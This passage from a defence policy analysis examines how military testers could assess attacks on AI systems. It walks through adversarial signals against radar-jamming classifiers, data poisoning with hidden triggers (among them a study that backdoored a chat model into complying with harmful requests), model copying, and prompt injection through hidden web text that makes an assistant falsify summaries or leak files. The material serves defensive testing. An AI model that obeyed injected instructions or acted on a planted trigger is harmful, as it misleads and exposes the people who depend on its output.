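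Testing for this attack would require both cyber and electronic warfare teams. Without the key, an electronic warfare team could shine light at the vehicle for a week and see nothing unusual. A cyber team might find the malware by examining the lidar's firmware, but might never consider that light could be used to send it commands. In a joint test, the cyber team could plant a harmless version of the malware, and the electronic warfare team could try to trigger it from realistic distances.

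Navigation satellites broadcast data as well as timing, so a false message could in principle trigger a software bug and crash a receiver. The same transmission could then count as spoofing if the receiver accepted the message and as a cyberattack if the message made its software fail. A practical rule is to bring in cyber testers whenever a signal makes software do something its designers never intended, and to leave false measurements to the electronic warfare team. This rule is hard to apply to trained models, because a model that reports an obstacle from a scatter of points is also doing something its designers never intended, yet its code contains no bug for a cyber team to find.

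### Electronic warfare systems that use AI

Militaries use receivers to identify enemy radars and radios from their signals. A warning receiver on an aircraft might compare incoming pulses with a library of known radars and show the crew which one is tracking them. A trained model can replace the library. Other models identify the type of jamming a radar is facing, or a signal's modulation, which is the way a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave.

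Deceiving such a model is an ordinary part of electronic warfare. Armed forces change their radars' signals so that enemy receivers won't recognise them, and the other side updates its libraries in response. An enemy who computes a small change to a signal to fool a classifier has the same aim but a more precise method. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes several ways to compute such changes for modulation classifiers, including standard methods from research on images.

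Xing and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, applied the idea to models that recognise radar jamming. Their simulated data contained ten types of jamming, and each of nine models identified at least 98% of the unaltered signals correctly. For each model in turn, the researchers computed changes to the signals, of at most 5% of full amplitude, designed to fool it, and then tried the altered signals on the other eight. On average, a model that the attacker had no access to misidentified 67% of the altered signals, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

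In simulation, the changes that confused the classifier did not weaken the deception signal's main false peak. One transmission could therefore create false targets and hide the type of jamming from the radar, which might then use the wrong countermeasure. The researchers used simulated signals because real engagement data are classified. The success rate also varied with the design of the models, averaging only 43% when the researchers computed the changes against recurrent networks and tested them on transformers, a quite different kind of model.

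The distinction between attacking the sensor and attacking the model matters less for these systems, because the model's only purpose is to identify hostile signals. A test that never tried to deceive it would be a poor electronic warfare test. The survivability manual already requires testers to report how likely a system is to identify a given enemy signal and how long it takes. They must also evaluate how well the military can update and distribute signal identifications, which for a trained model would presumably include retraining. These measures apply whether the system uses a signal library or a neural network.

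DoD's AI manual lists "cognitive electronic attack" and cyber survivability as separate examples of the operational and live fire testing it covers, which suggests that its drafters did not regard AI in electronic warfare as simply a branch of cyber. The manual does not define cognitive electronic attack, which usually means jamming that uses AI to choose or adapt its signals. The example could refer to testing an American jammer of this kind or to testing other systems against an enemy's. Because the manual excludes reinforcement learning, it would not cover a jammer that learns by trial and error which signals work best.

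### What test ranges can reproduce

Electronic warfare ranges and laboratories are good at recreating a crowded and hostile spectrum. Planners describe the frequency, waveform, power and movement of each transmitter, including friendly and civilian ones. DoD lets test teams combine live equipment with simulators that people operate (virtual elements) and forces that exist only in software (constructive elements). Testers can therefore see whether an aircraft still calculates its position correctly when a false satellite signal competes with the real one, and whether the crew notices the false signal.

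Safety concerns limit live tests. The survivability manual warns that GPS jamming from an aircraft during a test can degrade navigation for nearby airliners. Testers can move some testing indoors, where researchers already use equipment ranging from hobbyist software radios to commercial satellite signal simulators. A simulator that feeds a receiver by cable avoids interference, but it bypasses the antenna and so cannot test defences that check which direction a signal comes from.

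Attacks on models are harder to reproduce with a threat simulator, which is usually equipment that imitates a known enemy transmitter. Testers have to describe how they validated their simulated threats, normally by comparing them with intelligence about the real ones. An enemy may not yet have made a signal to attack a new American model, so testers may have nothing to compare theirs with. Their signal may also stop working when the model is next retrained. Testers could instead validate their assumptions about the enemy's transmitter power, signal quality and likely knowledge of the model, and have specialists compute the most effective signal within those limits.

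The equipment also has to be precise enough to reproduce changes as small as 5% of amplitude. A simulator that reproduces an enemy jammer's main features could still distort changes that small, making the model look safer than it is. Xing and colleagues tried to make their signals more robust by including random time shifts, phase changes and noise when computing them, much as designers of painted patterns average over many views. Testers would have to transmit the signals to a real receiver to find out whether that is enough.

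Testers would also need to record the model's answers and confidence scores, as well as whether the receiver lost its target, and compare the results with ordinary jamming of the same power. Without that comparison, they could mistake the effect of a stronger signal for a weakness in the model. Reports on how much jamming power an attack requires would not separate the two, since two signals of equal power can affect a model very differently.

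Much of what testers lack is machine-learning expertise and access to the model, and the AI manual already provides for the access. DoD requires program managers to give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and it wants test organisations to help write contracts that provide access to the trained parameters. Machine-learning specialists could use these to compute signals for a spectrum crew to transmit on the range. Testers would need to recompute the signals and book more range time for each major version of the model.

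## Are poisoned data, copied models and hostile prompts cyber problems?

Copying a model is mostly a cyber problem, because the enemy has to obtain the model's file or query the model, and cyber testers know how to try both. Poisoned data and hostile prompts are only partly cyber problems, because an enemy can use either without breaking into anything, and the damage appears only when the system is performing its task. Cyber testers are well placed to look for ways an enemy could deliver these attacks, but they need help from machine-learning specialists and a unit in the field to measure the effects on a mission.

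### How poisoning plants a hidden trigger

An attacker who poisons training data adds examples with wrong answers. In the orange mark example, the developers then unknowingly train the recogniser to

minimise Σ L( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ) + Σ L( f(zⱼ + m), "empty road" )

The first sum covers the clean pictures xᵢ and their correct labels yᵢ. The second covers the attacker's pictures, which show trucks zⱼ with the orange mark m. As before, f is the recogniser and L is the loss.

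The recogniser can make both sums small by treating the mark as a sign of an empty road. It could not do so if it ignored the mark, because trucks are labelled "truck" in the first sum and "empty road" in the second. If no clean picture contains the mark, treating it this way adds almost no error on clean pictures, so the training run looks ordinary to the engineers.

The developers' own checks may make things worse. Under DoD's AI manual, validation data come from the same population as the training data. If that population includes the attacker's pictures, some of them will be in the validation set with their false labels, and the recogniser will be scored as correct when it calls a marked truck an empty road. The testers' independent dataset avoids this mistake, but it exposes the trigger only if it happens to include marked trucks. Without them, the poisoned model's recall is 0.90, the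 same as a clean model's.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share, such as 0.1%, which made large language models look fairly safe because 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to plant.

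Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The poisoning was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

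The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 50. The models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents finished above 200.

Experiments with other behaviours produced similar results. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong, and its scores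 on standard benchmarks barely changed.

They tested one defence, further training on clean text. It slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, which had worked almost every time at first. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, but they had only three cases to compare and drew no general rule. They did not test whether triggers planted in early training survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

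The experiments used only text, so a test planner can't use them to estimate how many pictures it takes to poison an aircraft's recogniser. The main experiment also planted a crude fault that any user would notice. An enemy would prefer a subtler fault, such as leaving one unit out of an assistant's summaries, and planting it may take more examples. But a program can no longer dismiss poisoning just because its training set is huge.

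### How queries copy a model or reveal its data

Suppose a simple model scores targets by multiplying each of ten measurements by a secret weight, then adding the results and a secret constant. An attacker who sends 11 well-chosen queries and sees the exact scores can solve 11 equations for the 11 unknown numbers and recover the whole model.

A recogniser has millions of weights, so the attacker usually settles for an imitation. They send pictures x₁ to xₙ, record the answers, and train a new model g to

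minimise Σ L( g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ) )

The enemy trains the copy on the original model's answers instead of human labels. If the copy makes similar mistakes on painted trucks, the enemy can use it to compute patterns, even if the two models differ elsewhere.

Queries can also reveal training data. A model is often more confident about examples it was trained on than about similar new ones, so an attacker can guess whether a particular picture was in the training set by comparing the model's confidence on it with its usual confidence. A language model may also reproduce passages it has memorised. If a military assistant was trained on internal reports, leaking a few such passages could do more harm than the loss of the model itself.

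Outsiders can't submit images to the example aircraft, so the enemy would probably copy its recogniser from a wreck. Cyber testers are well prepared for that. DoW's list of cyber tests includes reverse engineering and checks of anti-tamper measures, and for embedded devices it suggests soldering equipment and logic analysers to extract data from the hardware. A team could take a damaged aircraft and try to recover the model within a week. For an assistant on a headquarters network, the testers could log in as an ordinary user and see how many queries they can send before anyone notices.

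In a full test, specialists would receive the recovered model and use it to compute patterns for the next flights. If the team recovers nothing, testers have a reason to give more weight to patterns computed without access to the model.

### How a document can redirect a language model

A language-model assistant receives the user's request and any document it has to read as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the document starts and train the model to treat its contents as information rather than instructions, but the model may still follow an instruction in the document. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection.

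Suppose a headquarters uses an assistant to summarise reports from public websites. The enemy publishes an article and adds, in tiny white letters, an instruction to report that a certain bridge has collapsed. An officer who opens the page sees only the article, but the assistant reads all the text and may report the collapse in its summary. If the assistant can also search internal files and send messages, the enemy could hide an instruction to send a file to an outside address.

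A forged news story about the bridge would be ordinary deception because it could also fool a human analyst, whereas the white letters work only on a machine. The inflatable tank and the painted roof differ in much the same way.

Three of the earlier tests for a cyberattack again give conflicting results. The attack counts as cyber by its path, because the text arrives through a network, and by its effects, because the false summary damages the integrity of information and the leaked file damages confidentiality. It doesn't count as a break-in, because the enemy owns the web page and the headquarters chose to collect it.

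Cybersecurity protects well against the leak. An assistant without permission to send messages can't send a file, however persuasive the hidden text is. Permissions protect much less against the false summary, because the assistant's job is to write summaries.

Testers also need to measure how often a hostile prompt works, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose a hidden instruction works 2% of the time and the assistant reads 50 documents containing it each day. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A tester who tried the instruction 50 times would have a 36% chance of seeing no success and reporting that the assistant was safe. As with painted trucks, testers also need a comparison group, which in this case is the same documents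 without the hidden text.

### The case for cyber testing

Poisoning often begins with someone who has access to the developer's data, and cyber testers look for such access. DoW directs its cyber working groups to seek contract terms that give the government physical access to contractors' facilities and to their suppliers' development environments. Cyber test plans must also describe how the team will assess the supply chain and insiders as routes of attack. Field tests of effectiveness don't give testers comparable access to a data-labelling company.

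Labelling companies are a plausible target. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could infiltrate these contractors, though they add that researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of public data. A cyber team could, with permission, pose as a dishonest labeller and submit 50 pictures of marked trucks as "empty road". If the pictures reached the training set, the program would have a flaw to fix, whether or not they would have changed the recogniser.

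Cyber tests can also cover how the software is made. In "software factory testing", testers try to break in through the people, processes and tools that produce the software. They might find that any engineer can change labels without leaving a record, or that nobody checks who uploaded a batch of pictures. Fixing these problems early is much cheaper than retraining a recogniser after a failed flight test.

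Cyber testers already look for misuse, which is useful when testing for hostile prompts. DoW's list of tests includes "system misuse and abuse testing", which examines how people might use a system in unexpected ways. A team testing a headquarters assistant this way would have good reason to put instructions in material that the designers expected the assistant only to read.

### Where a cyber test falls short

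The first difficulty is that an attacker can poison a model through public data. According to research that Souly and colleagues cite, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model, although the two figures come from different datasets. Because anyone can edit Wikipedia, the attacker would not need to break into the developer's servers, so a penetration test of those servers would correctly find no intrusion and miss the poisoning.

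The access conditions in DoD's survivability manual are broad enough to include such an attacker, but the remedy is to choose and filter data more carefully, which is more a machine-learning task than a network-defence one.

Cyber scans also do little to detect poisoned models. DoD requires scanning tools to look for at least the flaws listed in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue. Such a scan may find a bug in the software that loads the recogniser, but it won't find a trigger that one enemy planted in one model. The trigger has no entry in the catalogue, and it exists only as a pattern across the model's weights, so there is no suspicious line of code to find.

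A checksum is a short number computed from a file to show whether anyone has changed it. If someone uses the maintenance laptop to swap the recogniser for another model, the checksum changes, which gives the defenders proof. A matching checksum can mislead them, though, if the developer trained the recogniser on poisoned pictures. The official file is then the poisoned one, so its checksum will match on every aircraft.

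Trying random inputs is also a poor way to find a trigger. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 250 years. Testers with full access to a model can search more efficiently, for instance by computing which inputs change its answers most, but a failed search does not prove that the model has no trigger.

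Restoring an earlier version, a standard response to a cyberattack, may also fail. DoD's AI manual asks test organisations to support the ability to roll back a fielded system. Rolling back works if an attacker has swapped a file. But if last year's recogniser was trained on the same poisoned pictures, it also ignores marked trucks, and the defenders may believe they have solved the problem. A recovery test should therefore check when the poisoned pictures entered the data and which versions were trained on them.

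### How to test an attack that takes months

An operational test usually lasts days or weeks, and the recogniser is normally finished before the test starts. To poison the recogniser during the test, testers would have to plant pictures, wait for the developer to collect them and retrain, and then take delivery of the new model, which the developer would later have to discard. Planting false material on public websites would be worse, because it could end up in other people's training data.

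Testers can try data poisoning during a test event if the system is still learning then. DoD requires test plans to state how often developers train the models and whether any training happens during test events. If a recogniser learns from each day's flights, testers could feed it mislabelled images of trucks on Monday and look for the effect on Friday. Testers can also try hostile prompts live, because an AI assistant reads a document containing one within seconds.

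For other systems, it helps to split the risk into parts:

P(mission failure from poisoning) = P(entry) × P(trigger works, given entry) × P(mission failure, given a working trigger)

Entry means the poisoned data reach the training set. No practical test measures all three factors at once. The main alternatives to live poisoning each provide evidence on different factors.

Specialists can prepare a compromised model by training a copy of the recogniser further on marked trucks with false labels, then load it onto a test aircraft. Souly and colleagues used a similar shortcut when they resumed training from a saved model to avoid more full runs. Before the flight, the specialists should check that the copy misses trucks with the mark but still finds trucks with no mark or a similar one. Otherwise, if the attack fails in the field, the cause could simply be a bad trigger.

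The flight then gives direct evidence on the last factor. Testers can see whether the mark still works through dust and from 100 metres up, whether the soldier becomes suspicious, and whether the unit finds the convoy some other way. They learn nothing about entry, because they loaded the model themselves, and little about the middle factor, because a trigger added at the end of training may be stronger than one an enemy slipped in at the start. They also need to control the file strictly so that the compromised recogniser never reaches an ordinary unit.

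In a cyber test, a **white card** lets the team skip part of an attack, such as gaining initial access, and continue as if that part had succeeded. DoW allows this when the system is too fragile or too important to attack for real, or when the team has failed to get in but the program still wants to see how the system would react. For the aircraft, the team might use a white card to assume that the enemy has put 300 marked pictures into the training set and that the developer has trained on them.

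The test's value depends on what happens next. The testers could load a prepared model, so that the card replaces only the break-in. Or they could simulate the effect by having a controller remove the recogniser's marks from the soldier's screen whenever a marked truck appears. This is cheap and safe, and it shows what the soldier does when the road seems empty. But the controller decides how often the recogniser fails, so the test can't show how often a real trigger would work. If the controller announces the attack, the test also can't show whether anyone would have detected it.

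A white card in effect sets one or more of the factors to 1. Suppose the true values are 0.1 for entry, 0.5 for a working trigger and 0.8 for mission failure. The overall risk is 4%, but in a test that used white cards for the first two steps, the mission would fail in 80% of trials. Both numbers are correct, but a commander who mistook the 80% for the overall risk might ground a useful aircraft.

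**Inspection of data records.** DoD requires a program's test master plan or strategy to include data cards, which document where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and its intended use. The cards can help show where poisoned data could have entered. For example, they might show that a fifth of the pictures came from a public website, or that one subcontractor labelled every picture of a truck. They do not show whether the pictures themselves have been poisoned.

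Finding poisoned data by hand can require checking thousands of samples. If 250 poisoned pictures are spread through a million, an inspector who looks at 1,000 random ones has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. Reaching 95% would take roughly 12,000 pictures. The inspector would probably recognise a poisoned picture, since a truck labelled "empty road" is an obvious error. Automated checks can cover the whole set, for instance by flagging labels that differ from a second model's predictions.

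Even a complete search of the training data can miss some attacks. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers made a language model learn responses to certain prompts that never appeared in its training data, so a search for those prompts would have found nothing.

The best test probably combines these methods. The cyber team tries to get harmless marked pictures through the supplier's checks, specialists train a compromised copy of the model with as many marked pictures as got through, and a unit flies with it. DoW's cyber manual permits something close to this. When a full attack is unsafe or impractical, testers may split it into separate events, provided they collect enough data to evaluate the system as if they had run a single test. The results still need careful interpretation because the supplier may tighten its checks between the first and last events.

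### Which rules cover military language models?

The evidence on poisoning is strongest for language models, but the Pentagon's clearest requirement to test for poisoning is in its AI manual, which excludes generative AI. A requirement to test language models for poisoning would have to come from the manuals on survivability and on cyber testing during development.

DoW's cyber manual is the more useful of the two. Its entry on AI doesn't mention prompts, though "other attacks" could include them. The manual's definition of a cyberspace threat is a better basis for testing hostile prompts. It covers anything that may harm operations through an information system by unauthorised access, disclosure or modification of information, among other means. Hidden text that makes an assistant send out a file causes disclosure, and hidden text that falsifies a summary arguably modifies information. But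 the definition is so broad that it could be stretched to cover the painted roof too.

A planner can therefore justify testing hostile prompts as a cyber threat during development. The manual does not specify how many prompts to try, how skilled the attackers should be, or what failure rate is acceptable. A team could enter ten well-known hostile instructions, see the assistant ignore them, and report that it had considered hostile prompts. The survivability manual's entry on AI doesn't mention prompts either, though its mission evaluations with trained users should include officers who act on false summaries.

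More detailed guidance could come from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whom DoD's AI manual makes responsible for guidance and best practices on testing AI in the department's systems. By February 2026 this official worked for the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees developmental testing, so methods for testing against hostile prompts may reach developmental testers first. Operational testers could use the same methods, but would still need their own way to measure how a false summary affects a headquarters.

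Suppose the aircraft's recogniser passes its findings to a language model, which writes a report for the soldier. The AI manual doesn't specify whether one generative component takes the whole system out of scope. But when a system contains several models, the manual requires testers to consider each one and the combined outcome. The most sensible reading is that its requirements still apply to the recogniser, and that testers should check how the recogniser's errors affect the written report.

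If the language model also receives the pictures, an enemy could paint an instruction in large letters on the truck's roof, telling any machine that reads it to report an empty road. Both groups of testers would recognise this attack, cyber testers as a hostile prompt and effectiveness testers as a painted truck.

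## Who may run the test, and who pays for it?

If a planner classifies an attack on AI as a cyber threat, fewer people are allowed to play the enemy in the test. On Defense Department networks, a red team needs certification from the National Security Agency. Electronic warfare teams need certification from a military service. The department doesn't certify people who compute paint patterns to fool image-recognition systems, so anyone may do it, but a program manager has no official way to judge their skill. The program buying the weapon pays for most test events, and public budgets don't show how much of that money goes to testing attacks on AI.

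### Who certifies the attackers

*DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), Department of Defense Instruction 8585.01, sets the rules for cyber red teams. The NSA certifies a team, and US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, then accredits it. The NSA evaluates whether the team can imitate a hostile cyber force without much risk to the networks it crosses. A careless red team could disrupt a working headquarters, or defenders could mistake a real intruder for the red team.

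Unless the department's chief information officer grants a waiver, a certified team has to fill three roles: attacking systems the department is buying, sometimes openly and with the owner's help; attacking live networks while only a few trusted people know; and playing the enemy in military exercises. A group of machine-learning specialists who wanted only to test new weapons would need a waiver to qualify.

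The department also has ordinary cyber assessment teams, which don't need this certificate and can do cooperative work once the official responsible for a network gives permission. AI specialists could probably join the first stage of cyber testing fairly easily. The restrictions matter more in the second stage, when someone has to act as the enemy.

DoD's survivability manual makes the program manager responsible for finding the teams. Its NSA requirement applies to tests on the department's information networks. Flying an aircraft over painted trucks on a closed range doesn't involve those networks, so the requirement wouldn't apply even if the planner called the paint a cyber threat. But a separate paragraph requires operational testers to represent contested cyberspace with a red team that meets instruction 8585.01, with no exception for closed ranges. A planner who writes "cyber" in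 an operational test plan may therefore have to book a certified team, even if that team has never computed a paint pattern.

The department does not appear to have created an equivalent certificate for AI attack teams since then. In its February 2026 cyber manual, the department refers testers to instruction 8585.01 and its directive on the cyber workforce. It leaves the services to set their own training and certification standards for people who do cyber testing during development. The closest thing to an AI qualification is the job description for an "AI test and evaluation specialist" in the department's framework of cyber jobs. That covers the skills one person should have, whereas the NSA certificate covers a whole team's ability to act as an enemy.

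AI specialists could also temporarily join a certified team. The Department of Defense tells the NSA to maintain standards for "cyber personnel" who augment these teams, which may include contractors. This arrangement would also make it easier to bring in tools, because an accredited team can bring its approved attack software onto a department network without separate authorisation, while a machine-learning group bringing its own would normally need it.

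Certified teams may be hard to book. The services report each year on the requests their teams could not meet, and the chief information officer is supposed to have a process for ranking requests. Current figures do not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how long a program has to wait. If planners label every decoy and painted roof as a cyber threat, they will lengthen the wait for teams whose main skill is breaking into computers.

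### What each group can do

The groups have different skills, and none of them could test all the attacks on the example aircraft alone.

| Group | Who approves it | What it does well | What it could miss on the example aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber red team | NSA and Cyber Command | Getting into networks, software, data links and weapon systems | A paint pattern that fools the recogniser |
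| Electronic warfare team | Its military service | Transmitting realistic hostile signals | A weakness in the trained model that needs no transmission |
| Operational test agency | Its service makes it the official tester | Running trials with ordinary troops and measuring the results | The most harmful pattern, unless specialists supply it |
| AI specialists | Nobody | Computing patterns and triggers from a model | How an enemy would get the model, and how soldiers would react |

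Cyber testing and testing attacks on military AI require some of the same skills. The Department of Defense expects cyber red teams to work with radio frequencies and data links as well as ordinary internet traffic, so they may be able to send commands to hidden software by radio. The department's instruction does not mention cameras or AI.

Data poisoning doesn't always need a cyber team either. A prospective bidder for SABER, DARPA's program to build a model AI red team, asked whether a team that planned to poison data had to include cyber experts. DARPA replied that cyber was one option and that physical or electronic warfare methods might also work. For example, an enemy could park oddly marked trucks where an aircraft regularly collects pictures for retraining a model.

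### Red teaming at the Chief Digital and AI Office

According to DoD, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI and must work with the developmental and operational test offices on shared tools. Neither duty includes certifying attack teams.

The office's best-known red-teaming exercise tested language models in military medicine. In a pilot whose results were announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Large groups of ordinary users are good at finding faults that other users will run into, but are less likely to find a weakness that an enemy would need a copy of the model and a week of computing to discover. The exercise also did not cover cameras or weapons.

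The office's open-source test tools are more relevant to the aircraft. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability includes a software library for evasion attacks against image models. Engineers could use it to compute candidate patterns for a truck's roof, but to test them they would still need someone to paint the trucks and a unit to fly the aircraft over them.

### DARPA's SABER program

DARPA wrote in its solicitation for SABER that the department has well-established processes for operational cybersecurity testing but not for testing the security of AI. It planned two exercises, each with four one-week experiments spread over nine months. In the first exercise, the red team would try to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it would try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strike.

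The red team starts without passwords, hidden access or copies of the models. DARPA said it would vary how much the attackers know, from full access to the model to almost none. This should help show how much harm an enemy can do without being given the model, which published experiments often don't test. DARPA also planned to test pipelines that contain poisoned data, but it did not promise that the defenders would retrain their models on any data the red team planted.

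SABER's scope depends on which part of the system an attack affects. According to DARPA, breaking into a vehicle's computer to change the model's weights is in scope, but breaking in to take over the steering directly is not, even if the result is the same. Like printed patterns, cyber and electronic warfare count as ways of reaching the AI. A test organisation that copied this rule would have one team test both painted roofs and altered model files, with cyber specialists brought in for the files.

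DARPA measures the red team with a score called ARTE, for "AI red team effectiveness":

ARTE = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money needed to prepare and deliver the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three w's are weights that DARPA chooses for each exercise. A higher score is better for the red team. DARPA expects the score to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

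This works reasonably well for comparing attacks, but it describes the danger to a vehicle poorly. Suppose the weights are all 1/3, and an attack leaves the vehicle with 80% of its normal speed (P = 0.8). If time (T) and cost (C) are both 0.5, the score is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. The red team could reach the 40% target by cutting T and C to 0.24 each, without slowing the vehicle more. If T and C stayed the same, it would have to slow the vehicle to about 29% of normal speed. A commander would need to see P separately, since "ARTE rose by 40%" could describe either result.

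The program excludes generative AI, and DARPA is not paying anyone to develop defences, although the red team will share its findings with the defenders. Participants in the exercises need a secret clearance, which is understandable for tests of military systems but keeps out many of the university researchers who develop these attacks.

SABER is also fairly small, judging by its public contracts. DARPA made awards to Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin's was worth $4,699,075, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) put BAE Systems' at $3.9 million, for a total of about $8.6 million. The full program probably costs more, because DARPA expected to make several awards for attack tools and one for combining them, and the program also needs a government team and the vehicles.

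If the planned 24 months began with those awards, the ground vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, the drone exercise runs from March to November 2027, and the program ends in January 2028. On that schedule, the red team would have completed three of the four ground experiments by December 2026, but DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

SABER's tools will need an owner when the program ends. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, program manager Nathaniel Bastian listed the operational test office, Cyber Command and the NSA among SABER's partners. Since the NSA and Cyber Command already approve cyber red teams, they could use SABER's methods to write a standard for AI red teams. Neither seems to have announced a plan to do so, and their standard might suit their own teams but leave out people skilled in physical attacks,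 such as using paint to fool an AI system.

### Who pays for what

DoD's cyber guidebook tells program managers to fund all operational cyber test events. DoD's survivability manual makes them responsible for a wider range of resources, including test ranges, red teams, spectrum teams, equipment that testers can destroy, repairs and retests. These responsibilities apply to every category of threat, so the program would probably still pay if the painted roof were classed as an effectiveness problem, though the program manager would have to buy different things.

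A program that books a cyber red team uses a capability that other organisations have paid to build and maintain between tests. The Department of Defense requires the services to fund their cyber red teams' training and tools, while the NSA and Cyber Command provide money and staff for certification and accreditation. No comparable standing team exists for attacks on AI, so the first program to ask for a serious test with painted trucks may have to pay for the specialists and their tools as well as the flights.

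The program may have to pay for the test again with each major version of the recogniser, possibly after it has spent most of its development budget. A manager who can't afford both will probably fix a faulty engine rather than run a second round of tests with painted trucks.

Responsibility for shared equipment is spread across several offices:

- **Cyber ranges.** The under secretary for research and engineering oversees them through the Test Resource Management Center, according to DoW. Individual programs still have to arrange and budget for their use.
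- **Links between ranges.** DOT&E supports work on a network that lets land, air, sea, space, cyber and spectrum systems take part in the same test. This would be useful for jamming the aircraft's data link at one site while a cyber team attacks its ground station from another.
- **Threat simulators.** The services buy much of this equipment, and the department also has a central fund for test investments.
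- **AI test data.** Someone has to photograph and label painted trucks for the testers' independent dataset. It is unclear whether a shared fund covers this or each program has to pay.

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) is the public list of research, development and test programs in the fiscal 2027 budget. Recent editions have had separate lines for threat simulator development, central test investment, live fire testing and the operational test office's own activities. But a line's total doesn't show how much went to testing attacks on AI. Money for testing a particular aircraft is usually in that aircraft's own line, mixed with money for engineering.

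Readers therefore can't tell from the list what the department spends on evasion or data poisoning tests, or whether the total is rising. A common suspicion is that programs choose whichever label makes the test cheaper, but checking this would require the budgets of individual tests, showing what a program paid for a cyber red team, a spectrum crew or a set of painted trucks.

### Which systems the law covers

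Two statutes require most of the testing of large weapons. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code requires major defence programs to complete operational testing before they go beyond low-rate initial production, when the first small batches are made. Section 4172 sets the same deadline for survivability and lethality testing, also called live fire testing.

Section 4172 requires live fire testing of a vehicle, weapon platform or conventional weapon if it has features that protect its users in combat and is a "major system", a status that depends mainly on cost. The Secretary of Defense can add other systems. Large munitions and missile programs need lethality tests. The Secretary can waive full live fire testing by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain how the department will assess the system instead.

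Congress wrote these rules with shells and missiles in mind. The statute describes survivability testing as firing munitions at a system configured for combat, with the main emphasis on casualties among its users. In section 223 of Public Law 117-81, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, Congress told the department to expand survivability and lethality testing to non-kinetic threats, such as cyberattacks, electromagnetic spectrum operations and directed energy weapons. It also told the department to develop digital models for such testing, which could reduce the number of expensive physical trials.

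Section 223 does not name attacks on AI, and the painted roof fits none of its examples well. The list is open-ended, so the department may include painted roofs, but a program's lawyer could argue that Congress never required it to.

The example aircraft is probably outside section 4172 because it is small, fairly cheap and has nobody on board to protect. Section 223 is broader and covers any warfighting capability that can degrade, disable, deceive or destroy forces or missions, but an unarmed scout doesn't clearly qualify. An armoured vehicle carrying soldiers and using the same recogniser would almost certainly be covered if the program were large enough.

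The Department of Defense's own rules go further than the statutes. Its survivability manual still covers the aircraft, whichever acquisition route the program uses. But the department can rewrite a manual without asking Congress, so this duty is less secure than a statutory one.

A large program has a legal duty to test under either label. If painted roofs count as an effectiveness issue, they belong in the operational tests that section 4171 requires. If they count as a survivability threat, the program must consider them under section 4172 and section 223. Small programs, which are likely to produce many of the department's AI-enabled drones, have more room to avoid the tests.

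### The operational test office after the cuts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's May 2025 order limited the operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The order reduced the number of people who check whether test plans include the right attacks. It did not directly reduce the number who can carry out those attacks, because the services' red teams and test agencies are not part of the office.

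Checking test plans takes a lot of work. For every program on the office's oversight list, DoD requires agencies to discuss draft plans with the office's staff, then submit final plans at least 30 days before a test. To notice that an otherwise good plan has no painted trucks, a reviewer needs to know something about machine learning as well as aircraft.

The Department of Defense also expects the office to oversee cyber tests of designated programs, arrange cyber red teams for assessments of the combatant commands, and help decide which requests for red teams come first. Some of these duties seem to rest mainly on the instruction rather than a statute, which would have made them easy to cut under Hegseth's order. It is unclear which ones the office still performs.

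In late 2026 the office still had its legal role but far fewer people to carry it out. GAO's criticism of the cuts concerned weapons testing in general. No public figures show how many cyber or AI specialists the office lost, or how many tests of AI-enabled systems went ahead without its review. The office removed its public reports from its website, which has made it harder to look for signs of a decline.

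Programs that treat attacks on AI as optional are the most likely to be affected. The operational test office used to be well placed to catch that mistake. For a program outside the office's oversight list, the service's own test agency may be the last independent organisation that could catch it.

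## What has to be reported, and to whom?

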